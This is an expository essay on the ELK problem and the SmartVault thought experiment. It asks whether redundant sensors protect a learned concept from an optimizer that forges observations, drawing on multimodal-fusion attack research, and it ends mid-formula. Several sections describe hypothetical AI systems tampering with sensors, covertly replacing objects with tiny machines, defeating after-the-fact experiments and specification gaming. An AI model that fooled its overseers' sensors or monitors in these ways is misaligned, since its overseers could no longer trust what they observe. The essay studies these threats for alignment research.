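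In the vault, a new sensor lets the owner observe and give feedback on one more fact. The theorem still applies to whatever remains unobserved, and an agent that imitates the evaluators can take the new sensor into account. But the theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty. It doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces an honest agent, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a network's internals. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center already suspected that better data alone would not be enough.

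### Sensors the model does not have to predict

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several ways of using extra sensors, the simplest of which is to hold some out. The operators never ask the model to predict the held-out readings, but show them to the people who answer questions about each training case, hoping they will notice tampering that the ordinary sensors miss. In the held-out scheme from the previous section, by contrast, the predictor forecasts every sensor and only the planner's score leaves some out.

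The proposal to hold out sensors fails if the model predicts them anyway. A human simulator could predict what all the sensors will show and report what a person would conclude from the full set, which need not take much more computation than doing the same for one sensor. It might detect the extra sensors, or infer from the operators' past behaviour where they probably are. It doesn't have to be exactly right, because when in doubt it can assume that a sensor is there and that somebody will look at it. A search procedure that uses this reporter to choose plans then favours plans that look right on the held-out sensors as well.

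This removes the advantage of secrecy, but it only partly undermines the premise that the difficulty of forging each channel adds up. Christiano gives a reason to think the model can predict one more sensor's reading with almost no extra computation, but fooling that sensor is a separate task that could still be difficult. For the forgery to succeed, the optimizer must also be able to act on its prediction without the effort outweighing the gain.

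One reader replied that operators control what data the model gets. They could train it on records from before they installed the new sensors and leave out any trace of their own plans. They could also train a judge to trust the new sensors, then replace the sensor data with a constant, uneventful stream when the judge scores plans, so that a plan gains nothing by fooling the sensors. According to the response in the comments, removing knowledge does make a real difference, because a model that knows little enough about what people can observe might have to assume that they see everything. But it is hard to hide a whole kind of sensor from a capable model, since a model can hardly know much about human civilization without knowing that people can build microphones.

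### Sensors that nobody built

In a more ambitious proposal, the operators install many kinds of sensors in many places, chosen at random, and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They could then show the judges predicted readings for thousands of sensors they never installed. An optimizer cannot tamper with those sensors because they don't exist.

The weak step is the move from sensors that exist to sensors that don't. Every sensor in the training data was real, so the model never had to learn to predict the reading of an imaginary one. If the model can distinguish real sensors from missing ones, it may treat a description of a missing sensor as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly. Forcing it to assume that the sensor exists, against strong evidence, might produce even stranger predictions. The protective argument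 assumes that each channel reveals the concept, but an imaginary sensor's reading may carry no information about the diamond.

Even a sensible answer about what an imagined sensor would have shown might not help. Suppose the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the imagined sensor had existed, the AI would have found it too, so an accurate account of what it would have shown may describe a tampered reading. The assumption that each added sensor takes extra effort to corrupt fails here, because the same ability to find and falsify sensors works on all of them, real or imagined. This version of the argument assumes a much more capable optimizer than the first, which only needs a model that knows what its operators have built.

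Readers proposed ways around both problems. One was to replace questions about an imaginary camera with geometry questions, such as which light would pass through a given point and what image it would form on a given surface. These questions have answers whether or not a camera is there. To teach the model to answer them, the operators could estimate the missing readings by other means and train on the estimates. The reply was that the model might then learn to predict whatever process produced the estimates, and that asking what an ideal sensor would show has the same problem as asking what is really going on. Another reader suggested having a separate AI write building instructions for each new sensor and including its construction in the situation the model predicts. Operators could test each design offline in many situations, which that reader thought much easier than solving ELK.

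*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries a related idea with language models. It trains a model under a range of oversight strengths and tells it how strong the oversight is, so that in use the model can draw on its knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator. Training included no ideal evaluator, just as nobody built the hypothetical sensors. The model might extrapolate to the truth, or to a more careful version of the evaluators it was trained with.

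### Experiments after the fact

The operators could also wait until the AI has acted and then investigate. If everything looks fine, they might ask another AI to design an experiment that would prove them wrong, such as an X-ray showing that the vault is empty.

An experiment requires someone to take an action and record the result. It fails if the AI has irreparably compromised the recording instruments, or if it has taken over the equipment that carries out the experiment, so that the operators see something other than what happened. One safeguard would be to run experiments through the same sensors and motors that the AI depends on, so that tampering with them would also impair the AI's ability to sense or act. Christiano finds three gaps in this safeguard. The AI may by then be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It may be able to tamper in a way that keeps the sensors useful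 to it while they look harmless to people. And it may have reason to tamper even if it loses some ability to act.

The experiment can also be the source of the tampering. An AI that gets credit for exposing problems might create one and then expose it, and if it can do that in any state of the vault, its evidence is worthless. One possible fix is to count only short experiments, since revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Christiano shows how this can fail with a hypothetical example in which tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo and reveal. A short experiment can expose a 200-step forgery, which takes 10 steps to reveal. But a 1,600-step forgery takes 150 steps to reveal, while producing suspicious evidence from scratch takes little more than 100, so the fix makes the heavily falsified vault look safer than an untouched one.

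In the most extreme case, an AI with very advanced technology secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and produce a yolk. The premise that each channel reveals the concept is then false for every possible instrument, because the readings depend on the machines instead of the objects. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simpler case, in which the observations are identical whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen and the camera hacked. No readout rule can tell two such worlds apart, since every rule gets the same inputs in both.

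The tiny-machine scenario rests on demanding assumptions. An AI that could build the machines could presumably also keep thieves out, so the scenario works only if the search ignores how much effort a plan takes, as the SmartVault's does, or if the diamond is already beyond saving. The overseers must also see nothing suspicious in a series of actions that in fact builds an army of machines, a condition Christiano states himself. One reader could not imagine the machines getting started without some small, well-placed sensor noticing them before they reached it. That objection holds only if the owner has installed such a sensor or can trust a forecast of what it would have shown.

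If no test works once the tampering is complete, the operators could try to catch it earlier by changing the plan slightly and checking whether the camera then shows something obviously impossible. An AI that controls what the camera shows could presumably make it show something slightly different, so a covert plan may closely resemble one that produces an impossible picture. The test fails if small changes to a covert plan stop the tampering altogether. In Christiano's example, the AI commits in advance to an exact sequence of 50,000 actions and arranges for any departure from it to shut the AI down. Every altered plan then produces no tampering, so the operators learn nothing from the comparison.

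A proposal in the prize contest used a similar comparison. In its example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. The camera records the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second, which is too fast to record. An honest reporter would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" between them. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a small internal change but a large change in the facts.

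### How much the counterexamples establish

Christiano claims only that these failures are possible. He thinks it would be interesting to find the most probable ones and estimate their probability, but says he is not doing that. The Alignment Research Center likewise wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The post is therefore compatible with the view that, in most real vaults, a dozen varied instruments would make guarding the diamond easier than fooling them all.

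The Alignment Research Center takes a worst-case approach because it fears that a method that works for AI at about human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. It tested this approach more widely through a contest, which drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The Center could describe a counterexample to each main family of proposals, which together covered about 90% of entries, though it also found new ideas among them. For some winning entries, it had to make further pessimistic assumptions about the world.

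In the exchange of comments described earlier, Christiano's side also accepted extra sensors, on the condition that the people doing the judging are really there. Meeting that condition is the hard part. If the optimizer can replace the judges, every channel that reaches the learned concept through their judgment fails, and adding more instruments for them to read does not help.

In *Returning to ARC*, which explains his return to lead the Alignment Research Center, Christiano addresses a broader risk. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. One way he expects control to fail is that people who have only untrusted advice become unable to recognise malicious behaviour, even when someone points it out. He says nobody knows when this will happen. The story of the tiny machines depends on a similar inability.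 He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, which involve explaining how a network produces its behaviour. The Center's earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* connected such explanations to the vault, as a way of telling a diamond that stays there from one that only appears to.

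## The case that the agent would not look for forgeries

The two previous arguments disagree about how hard it is to fake many channels at once, but both assume that something is trying to fake them. In the SmartVault this is true by design. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers need not build AI systems this way. On his view, an agent that values diamonds uses its concept of a diamond to decide what to do, but does not aim for a high reading on that concept. It would have no reason to look for fakes, so a concept that is fairly easy to fake might do little harm.

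### Planning as a search for high scores

Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that powerful AI will optimize hard enough for Goodhart's law to break any measure that is only approximately right, an assumption Turner disputes. Wentworth thinks this failure is avoidable. If engineers ensure only that a device's stray radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, a clever eavesdropper may still extract information using more complicated statistics. If the two share zero mutual information, no eavesdropper can learn anything, however hard they try. He wants definitions as robust as zero mutual information for the concepts that matter in alignment.

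In early 2023, readers of LessWrong debated whether safety requires a learned concept to withstand optimization pressure. One asked where the pressure would come from, since a system that tries to break its own safeguards must already have something badly wrong with it. Another answered that it comes from planning. An agent might have three neural networks, which predict the results of actions, suggest promising actions, and estimate how good each resulting situation is. The agent explores many sequences of actions and takes the one whose outcome gets the highest estimate. If the third network mistakenly gives some odd situation a huge estimate, the other two will tend to lead the agent there, even though no part of the agent is malicious.

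Turner agrees that a search like this finds fakes. He illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about her evaluations of his work or about working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But the boy who wants good evaluations notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better marks to plans that bring him near the teacher. As he gets smarter he finds stranger flaws, until a meaningless scribble on a blackboard earns the highest mark. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to write the scribble.

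Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He therefore recommends dropping designs in which a high evaluation is the goal, instead of adding evaluators. Adding scored sensors to the SmartVault would be the kind of patch he rejects.

### Values that guide the planning

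In Turner's account, a value is a collection of small influences on decisions, which past experience has strengthened. Someone who values candy reaches for it when they see it, thinks of the shop when they are hungry, and has perhaps thousands of other such habits. Deleting a few of them would not stop the person from valuing candy. The habits also do not add up to a quantity that the person tries to maximize. The input that would most strongly excite the candy-related parts of someone's brain would probably not be candy.

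He also sketches how an agent with such values might plan. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. It can also predict the results of its own thinking. For example, it could think about a simulated superintelligence that would trick it into believing the simulation produces diamonds. The agent can foresee that this would give it a false belief but produce no diamonds, so it works on better ways of making diamonds instead.

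A participant in the 2023 debate defended this idea with an analogy to image generation. Suppose a program rates how much a picture looks like a face. A search through all possible arrangements of pixels would probably find a strange pattern that gets a high rating without looking like a face. But the participant bet that if a generator trained on natural pictures of faces produced 10,000 images, the five with the highest ratings would all be faces. The generator almost never produces the strange patterns, so there would be almost none to select.

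Good habits can be enough protection, but only if they make lookalikes very rare compared with the number of plans the agent will ever consider. Suppose one in a million of the plans that an agent's habits produce is a lookalike that outscores every genuine plan. An agent that considers 10,000 plans for a decision then has about a 1% chance of coming across one. If it makes one such decision a day, the chance over a year is about 97%. If only one plan in a billion is a lookalike, the chance over a year is about 0.4%.

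An opponent in the debate proposed an agent that gives its score much more direct control. It picks a possible future h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where U is the score, T is a small number that sets how strongly the score counts, and the sum runs over all possible futures. With T = 1, a future that scores 20 points more than another is about 485 million times as likely. Even if the agent also had habits that made honest futures a million times more common, it would still favour a lookalike with a 20-point advantage by about 485 to 1. The habits would win only while the advantage stayed below about 14 points, the natural logarithm of a million.

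Both sides agreed that an agent that weighs every possible future would need a concept that withstands a hard search. Turner's defender thought this would take far too much computation, so nobody would build a capable agent this way. The opponent replied that efficient approximations exist for some kinds of model, and saw no reason why the plans they skip should happen to be the fakes. Turner's own sketch lies between the two designs. The agent considers only a few changes each round but keeps the ones that score better, and many small improvements can lead to a plan that its habits would almost never produce in one step.

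### Fooling the sensors and fooling the concept

A photograph in front of the vault's camera and a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal are different problems for an agent that plans. If the agent accurately predicts the state of the room and applies its concept to that prediction, it rejects a plan to hang up the photograph because the pedestal would be empty. This holds even if it searches hard for high scores. The SmartVault does worse because it scores the predicted picture instead of the predicted room.

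Turner's opponent in the debate accepted this, arguing that an agent that wants a million dollars would not alter its own memory to believe it had the money, because it would predict ending up with no money. But if its concept of money covers counterfeit notes, it may print them and see nothing wrong, although the people who trained it would. The disagreement is therefore mostly about things that fit the learned concept but not the concept people intended.

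The debaters used "liemond" for a fake that the agent's concept counts as a diamond and that is much easier to make than a real one. The opponent argued that a capable agent looks for easy ways to get what it values, so it will probably think of liemonds. Similarly, a person who values saving lives might decide that copying people into a pleasant computer simulation would save them. The person can come up with this idea through ordinary inventive reasoning, even though nothing in their past rewarded it.

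The defender replied that diamonds and liemonds come from different processes. An agent that asks how diamonds form, or visits a jeweller, will mostly learn how to get diamonds, and it won't build a liemond factory by accident. It would look for liemonds only if it also wanted the highest possible reading on its own concept. Its training rewarded it for diamonds, so it never acquired that aim.

This reply is convincing when making the fake requires a wholly different process, and less so when the agent reaches it through many small savings. Suppose an agent runs fleets of diamond factories and finds a change that saves 0.001% of the energy but adds slight impurities. Its concept may not settle whether the result is still a diamond. An agent that cares about diamonds could look for savings that raise no such question, or fix a purity limit before accepting the change. But it has to notice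 the question first, and if its concept counts the impure stones as diamonds, it has no reason to hesitate.

An agent can produce a fake by accident or because it was looking for one, and the owner can't tell which happened from a single fake. Adding a new test can reveal the difference. If the agent bought a fake from a jeweller who seemed honest, it will take a failed test as evidence that the purchase went wrong and want a better jeweller. If it wants high readings, it will look for a fake that passes the new test too. Greater intelligence helps the first agent avoid mistakes but makes the second better at finding fakes. An owner should therefore worry most when the fakes change to match each new test.

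One critic objected that Turner's distinction does not solve the owner's problem, because the agent can produce something the owner would not call a diamond whether it pursues an evaluator's idea of a diamond or its own. Turner's defenders accept that an agent might learn the wrong values, but argue that such an agent has no particular motive to widen the gap between its concept and the owner's, whereas an agent that pursues high evaluations benefits from every error the evaluator makes.

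### Searches outside the agent's planning

Even if the agent never plans to forge anything, other processes, most obviously training, can select for forgeries. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student rewarded for good homework copies somebody else's answers. A learning system can do the same without planning to. If it copies once by chance and gets a reward, training makes copying more likely.

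Turner distinguishes between a reward that shapes an agent's habits and a reward that the agent wants. A trained agent therefore need not want reward, but training could still give it a habit of forging. His opponent in the debate, using invented figures, imagined an agent that finds a new flaw in its value network every 100 training steps and exploits it for about 50 steps, until human feedback corrects the network. Each correction fixes one flaw, but nothing discourages the habit of trying odd tricks. The defender answered that honest habits earn rewards constantly and would gradually replace that habit. Which habit prevails would depend on how often flaws appear and how quickly people fix them.

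In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, compared training methods in which one learned system helps to train or check another. It subjectively rated the risk that the main system exploits the helper as high when the helper's score is the training signal. It rated the risk as low to medium when the helper only audits the finished system, and also when the main system learns by imitating examples, because training then only rewards matching them.

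Auditing is not entirely safe, because developers who act on the verdicts select for systems that pass, as with the held-out sensors. This selection amounts to a search for forgeries, even if no system plans one. Suppose a developer trains 20 systems and keeps the one whose diamonds score best. If each has a 5% chance of picking up a habit of making liemonds, there is a 64% chance that at least one has done so, and that one may well score highest.

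Even if the agent does not look for forgeries, outsiders can. FAR.AI describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. KataGo was playing to win, and its weakness mattered because another program was trained to exploit it. The attack still worked when KataGo searched through far more possible moves than it needs for superhuman play. In the vault, a thief or a dishonest dealer could look for similar weaknesses in an agent that sincerely wants diamonds.

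Turner adds that forgeries could also come from inside the agent, since one of its values may affect how a plan is framed so that the plan appeals to another. For example, a taste for luxury might lead the agent to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how much the purchase would help the economy. In people this is motivated reasoning. He guesses that it would disappear once an agent is smart enough to work out a compromise among its values.

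### What extra channels would still do

If Turner is right, the owner doesn't need so many channels that the agent would find forgery harder than acting honestly. Extra channels would still reduce accidents, because when the agent isn't choosing fakes that pass, the error rates of independent instruments multiply, as they do for ordinary faults.

Extra channels could also narrow the concept during training. If the training records include glass stones that look like diamonds but weigh too little, a system that learns from both the camera and the scale can exclude them. This helps only with lookalikes that differ from diamonds on some channel. An agent that wants real diamonds would have a reason to install better tests, because they would help its plans succeed, while an agent that wants high readings would have a reason to avoid them.

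How much redundancy protects the concept during training depends on how the reward combines the channels. Suppose that random exploration forges each of three channels 1% of the time, independently, so that it forges all three once in a million attempts. If the reward requires all three to be positive, training rarely has a complete forgery to reinforce. If the reward is the average of the channels, forging just one gives a third of the full reward, so training can reinforce that first and add the other two later.

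## Whether the learned concept uses all its channels

The protective argument assumes that the trained system uses every channel. But a system can learn to rely on the camera alone, no matter how well the scale and the light beam reveal the diamond. Ordinary training allows this because it rewards correct answers regardless of which channels the system used. Redundancy even encourages it, because the better each channel is on its own, the less the system gains by learning to use a second.

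### How training stops at one channel

A common training method has the system compute a score for "diamond present" and convert it into a probability. If the system gives the right answer probability p, its penalty is −log p, and each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5. When p reaches 0.99, the changes are 50 times smaller for the weights on every channel, including those the system has barely begun to use.

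Suppose a system judges whether a diamond is present by adding a weighted camera signal to a weighted scale signal. The two signals always agree in the training records, but the camera's is three times as strong. The camera's weight then grows three times as fast, and its contribution to the score (weight times signal) grows nine times as fast. When the system is 99% confident, the score is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, of which the camera supplies 4.1 and the scale 0.5. If a thief takes the diamond and forges the camera's signal, the scale reads empty, but the score only drops to 3.7 and the system is still 97.5% confident that the diamond is there. More training on the same records raises the system's confidence but leaves the ratio of the two contributions at nine to one.

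*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one of its experiments, the researchers made all the dog pictures brighter and all the cat pictures darker, and brightness starved the other features. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed that a small change in the data can trigger it. They trained a network on two classes of points that differed along two directions. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both directions. After a slight shift made a straight line sufficient, it used only one.

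Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put a price on each additional feature. They model a network as if it were choosing the rule that minimizes

L + N · e,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and e is the average error per example in bits. They estimate L from the extra error a network makes before it has seen enough examples, so a simple rule is one that a network learns quickly. It follows that a network should switch from a simple rule to a more accurate, complicated one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in e.

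In the vault example, each channel the system learns reduces what it gains by learning another. With the earlier figures for instruments that err 1% of the time, the camera alone leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per night, and the camera and scale together leave 0.021. Suppose that learning to read each extra instrument takes 300 bits, an invented figure. Adding the scale then becomes worthwhile after 300/0.060 = 5,000 nights of records. Adding the beam as a third channel takes about 16,000 nights, and a fourth instrument takes about 170,000. If the camera never erred in the records, no number of nights would be enough to make the system learn the scale.

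Marty and colleagues tested their theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into small digits and large ones. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was a harder but better one. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In a second setup, each picture also carried a small watermark that was highly predictive but required memorizing many patterns. Networks then relied on shape at first and moved to the watermark as the data grew. More data can therefore move a system away from one shortcut and later towards another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, and the theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, so it only roughly describes a system that blends several channels.

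### Experiments with equally good cues

The most direct evidence that networks ignore good information comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. The researchers built datasets in which many features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. A simple feature separated the two classes with a single cut. A complex one arranged them in five or seven alternating bands, so separating them took four or six cuts.

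To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them by giving each example the values from another example picked at random. In one experiment with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, the network still ranked the two classes perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled, but it was reduced to guessing when the simple one was. Networks could learn the complex features, since those trained with the simple feature removed reached 100% accuracy. The researchers also proved, for a small network and a simplified dataset, that training leaves the weights on the complex feature close to their starting values.

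The same pattern appeared in images with a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle underneath. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time. Networks sometimes relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. When a simple feature was right 95% of the time and complex ones were always right, the networks reached only about 95% accuracy.

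If a network averaged all its features, an attacker would have to change a large share of them to fool it. Shah and colleagues searched for small changes that would fool their trained networks, and more than 99% of the change went into the simplest feature. The attack therefore exploited a single channel, even though the data was fully redundant. Common remedies did not make the networks use the complex features. Shah and colleagues tried dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), penalties on large weights, training on deliberately altered examples, and using groups of separately trained networks.

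These datasets were artificial, and the researchers only conjecture that the results apply more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the early evidence came from partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined the term rigorously and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reviewing later work, reports that deeper networks showed a stronger preference for shortcuts in controlled experiments, and that the bias is present even in untrained networks with random weights.

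Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the broader pattern "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on surface regularities instead of the structure people wanted it to learn. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which reviews this research, gives the example of BERT, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another by cues such as shared words. It also describes how widespread *underspecification* is in machine learning, where several models that perform equally well in training behave differently in use.

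The usual shortcut relies on poor evidence, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence implies another. The vault's camera is different, because a picture of the diamond is good evidence that the diamond is there unless somebody forges the picture. An owner who checks the records for misleading clues will therefore find nothing wrong with the camera.

### Sensors that learn at different speeds

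Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, looked for the same imbalance in networks with two kinds of input. One network recognized hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, with a separate branch for each and links between them. It had learned to rely almost entirely on depth. When the researchers cut the links by replacing the information passing through them with its average, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour information.

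Their explanation is that a network relies on whichever input it learns from fastest. As a control, they gave both branches identical input. Individual networks could still favour one branch, but on average they favoured neither. With different inputs, the imbalance consistently favoured the same branch. Designers often keep models simple with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and this penalty made the imbalance worse.

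A second channel can also reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, each example had a grey picture of a digit and a coloured one, and the colour matched the digit closely in training but only loosely in testing. A network trained on only the grey pictures scored 99%, while one trained on both scored 45% because it had learned the colour. The researchers then measured which branch was learning faster during training and trained the other one more. This raised the score to 91% and slightly improved accuracy on two more realistic tasks. On the gesture task, however, it reduced the average imbalance only from about 0.4 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is perfect balance and 1 is complete reliance on one input. Three years later, *Multiscale Adaptive Conflict-Balancing Model For Multimedia Deepfake Detection* (2025) still described the neglect of inputs that are learned more slowly as a problem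 that designers have to correct.

### What happens when one source is corrupted

Self-driving cars can benefit from combining cameras with lidar, which measures distances with a laser and still works at night, when cameras fail. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows that combining sensors does not guarantee protection against an error in one of them. Suppose two sensors report the same quantity, and the correct answer is 10 times that quantity. A model that gives the sensors weights of 5 and 5 and a model that gives them weights of 1 and 9 both make no errors as long as the sensors agree, so clean training data does not favor either model. But if the second sensor is off by one unit, the first model's answer is off by 5 and the second's by 9.

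They then tested a car detector that uses a camera and lidar, adding heavy random noise to one source at a time. To protect the detector, they alternated between training on clean examples and training on examples with one noisy source, choosing the source whose noise caused the larger error. Training with noise on both sources at once protected it less.

Random noise is a mild test because it isn't chosen to cause errors. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used small changes selected to cause the largest possible error. The models had three sources and the attack altered only one, so accurate sources always outnumbered the altered one. The table gives each team's lowest score across the sources it corrupted. All scores have a maximum of 100, but the tasks and measures differ, so the rows are not comparable.

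| Test | Clean data | One source corrupted | One source corrupted, after protective training | Clean data, after protective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghosh: cars, easy cases | 76.4 | 47.4 | 71.7 | 76.3 |
| Kim and Ghosh: cars, moderate cases | 72.7 | 41.8 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| Yang and colleagues: cars | 93.5 | 1.6 | 85.1 | 90.6 |
| Yang and colleagues: kitchen actions | 30.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 31.4 |
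| Yang and colleagues: positive or negative film review | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 82.0 |

Altering one word per sentence in the text brought the model's score on the film reviews below 50, the score expected from guessing, even though the sound and video were intact.

Neglected channels cannot explain all of these failures. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each source and averaged the outputs, so no source was neglected. An attack on one source still cut car detection from 93.6 to between 3.1 and 12.6, because the average did not limit how much each model could contribute. Protecting a concept therefore requires both a system that has learned to read each channel and a way of combining the channels that stops any one from overriding the rest.

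The defence addresses the second problem by adding a small network that compares the three sources and predicts which one, if any, disagrees with the others. The model then gives most weight to a combination that leaves that source out. The small network identified the altered source more than 93% of the time on the driving data, where the sources overlap heavily, and between 73% and 89% of the time on the kitchen videos, where the picture, motion and sound share less information. Redundancy therefore helped once training forced the system to compare its channels.

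The defence takes little computation, since on the driving data the researchers retrained only about 3% of the model. They say it does not degrade performance on clean data, although car detection fell by 3 points and cyclist detection by about 2. The more serious limit is that they trained and tested it with only one source altered at a time. If an optimizer altered two of three sources so that they agreed with each other, the model might discard the unaltered one.

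Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, designed printed patches that hide objects from the camera and tested them on six detectors that combine camera and lidar. The untouched lidar gave little protection, even though lidar-only detectors do much better than camera-only ones. A patch on the object itself cut the average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. It cut the scores of the six combined detectors by 69% to 89%, compared with 90% for a camera-only detector.

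The effects of a patch on the road varied much more. It lowered the overall accuracy of two detectors by 57% and 38%, but changed the accuracy of the other four by less than 2%. Systems with the same sensors can differ greatly in how much a single corrupted channel affects them. The patches also worked in real photographs of pedestrians, which the researchers inserted into recorded driving data with the original lidar readings. In that test, the average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

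These patches make objects disappear, while the vault's optimizer would have to make a missing diamond seem present. A system that requires every channel to agree is easy to blind through one channel but hard to fool into seeing something that isn't there. The results of Cheng and colleagues therefore don't establish that attacking the camera alone could make a system detect a pedestrian who isn't there. Yang and colleagues come closer, because they report similar failures under targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give. All three teams studied specialized models that are now several years old, so their figures are a reason to test a newer system but don't predict how it will do.

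### Finding the smallest set that flips the concept

An owner can measure how many channels a learned concept depends on by interfering with its inputs. The scrambling used by Shah and colleagues is a good starting point, and the full test has four steps:

1. Collect nights on which the owner knows whether the diamond was there and all the channels were right.
2. Scramble one channel at a time, for example by replacing the camera's picture with one from a random night. The picture still looks ordinary but carries no information about this night.
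3. Contradict one channel at a time. On an empty night, insert a picture from a night when the diamond was there, and on a night with the diamond, insert a picture of an empty pedestal.
4. Repeat with pairs of channels, then groups of three, and so on, until the concept's value flips.

The number of channels an optimizer must forge is the size of the smallest group that can make the concept go high on a night without the diamond. Scrambling channels on nights with the diamond can fail to show how small that group is. If the concept goes high whenever any channel is positive, scrambling the camera on a night with the diamond changes nothing, because the scale still registers the diamond. The concept then looks robust, even though one forged camera picture would make it go high on a night without the diamond.

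An owner can estimate how many channels a system uses by finding the fewest forged channels that create a false diamond and the fewest that hide a real one. If the system counts m channels equally and needs k positives, these numbers are k and m − k + 1, which add up to m + 1. So if the owner has installed 14 instruments and two forgeries are enough in each direction, the system is probably using only three of them. The estimate fails if the system weights channels unequally, but a total far below 15 is still a warning.

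The owner should also record how far the score moves, not only whether the verdict changes. In the earlier example, the contradicting scale reduced the system's confidence from 99% to 97.5%, which shows that the system takes the scale into account but gives it little weight. The smallest group of channels that must be forged may also vary from night to night. If fooling the concept takes five forgeries on most nights but one in fog, an optimizer that can wait for fog or create it needs only one forgery.

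With 14 channels there are 16,383 possible groups, and a computer can try them all. With 60 there are more than a quintillion, so the owner has to search selectively. One method is to keep adding whichever channel moves the score most until the verdict changes. This finds a group that works but may miss a smaller one, so the result can overstate the protection.

For patches of a picture, Cheng and colleagues used a more efficient search. A computer altered the whole image to minimize both the detector's confidence in the objects and the size of the alteration. This produced a map of the areas where small changes lowered the detector's confidence most. For two of the six detectors, the map included the road and the background, so the researchers knew that a patch on the road would work. Those detectors depended on more than the pixels showing pedestrians, contrary to what a designer might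 assume.

### What the test leaves out

Inserting a recording from another night is a mild attack. Yang and colleagues found that tiny changes designed for the particular model did far more damage, so a system that withstands an inserted recording may still fail against them. An owner who expects a strong optimizer should therefore search for the most damaging input on each channel and treat the result as the best attack found so far.

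The test also covers only the channels on the owner's list. In the digit experiments of Marty and colleagues, networks with enough data came to rely on a watermark in the last column of the image. A vault system could pick up a mark that the recording software leaves on ordinary nights. If the owner swaps whole pictures, the mark moves with them, and the owner attributes its effect to the camera. An optimizer might then need to reproduce only the mark. The same experiments are a reason to repeat the test after further training, since more data can change which features a network uses.

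Finally, the size of the smallest set doesn't reflect how hard each channel is to forge. The owner also edits each channel's data separately, while an optimizer acts on the room, so a single act such as planting a counterfeit diamond could still forge all the channels in a smallest set of three.

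## Whether the channels fail separately

A system that reads every channel still gains little protection if the channels fail together. The vault's camera and light beam both rely on light crossing the room, so a haze that blurs the picture may also scatter the beam. Two AI models that judge whether a plan will keep the diamond safe may have learned the same false claim about locks from the same web pages. The channels in each pair share a weakness even though no single switch controls both, and an optimizer that finds that weakness can fool both channels with roughly the effort of fooling one.

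### What a set of correlated channels is worth

Statisticians measure this loss with an *effective number* of channels. Suppose n channels make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of the n readings is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

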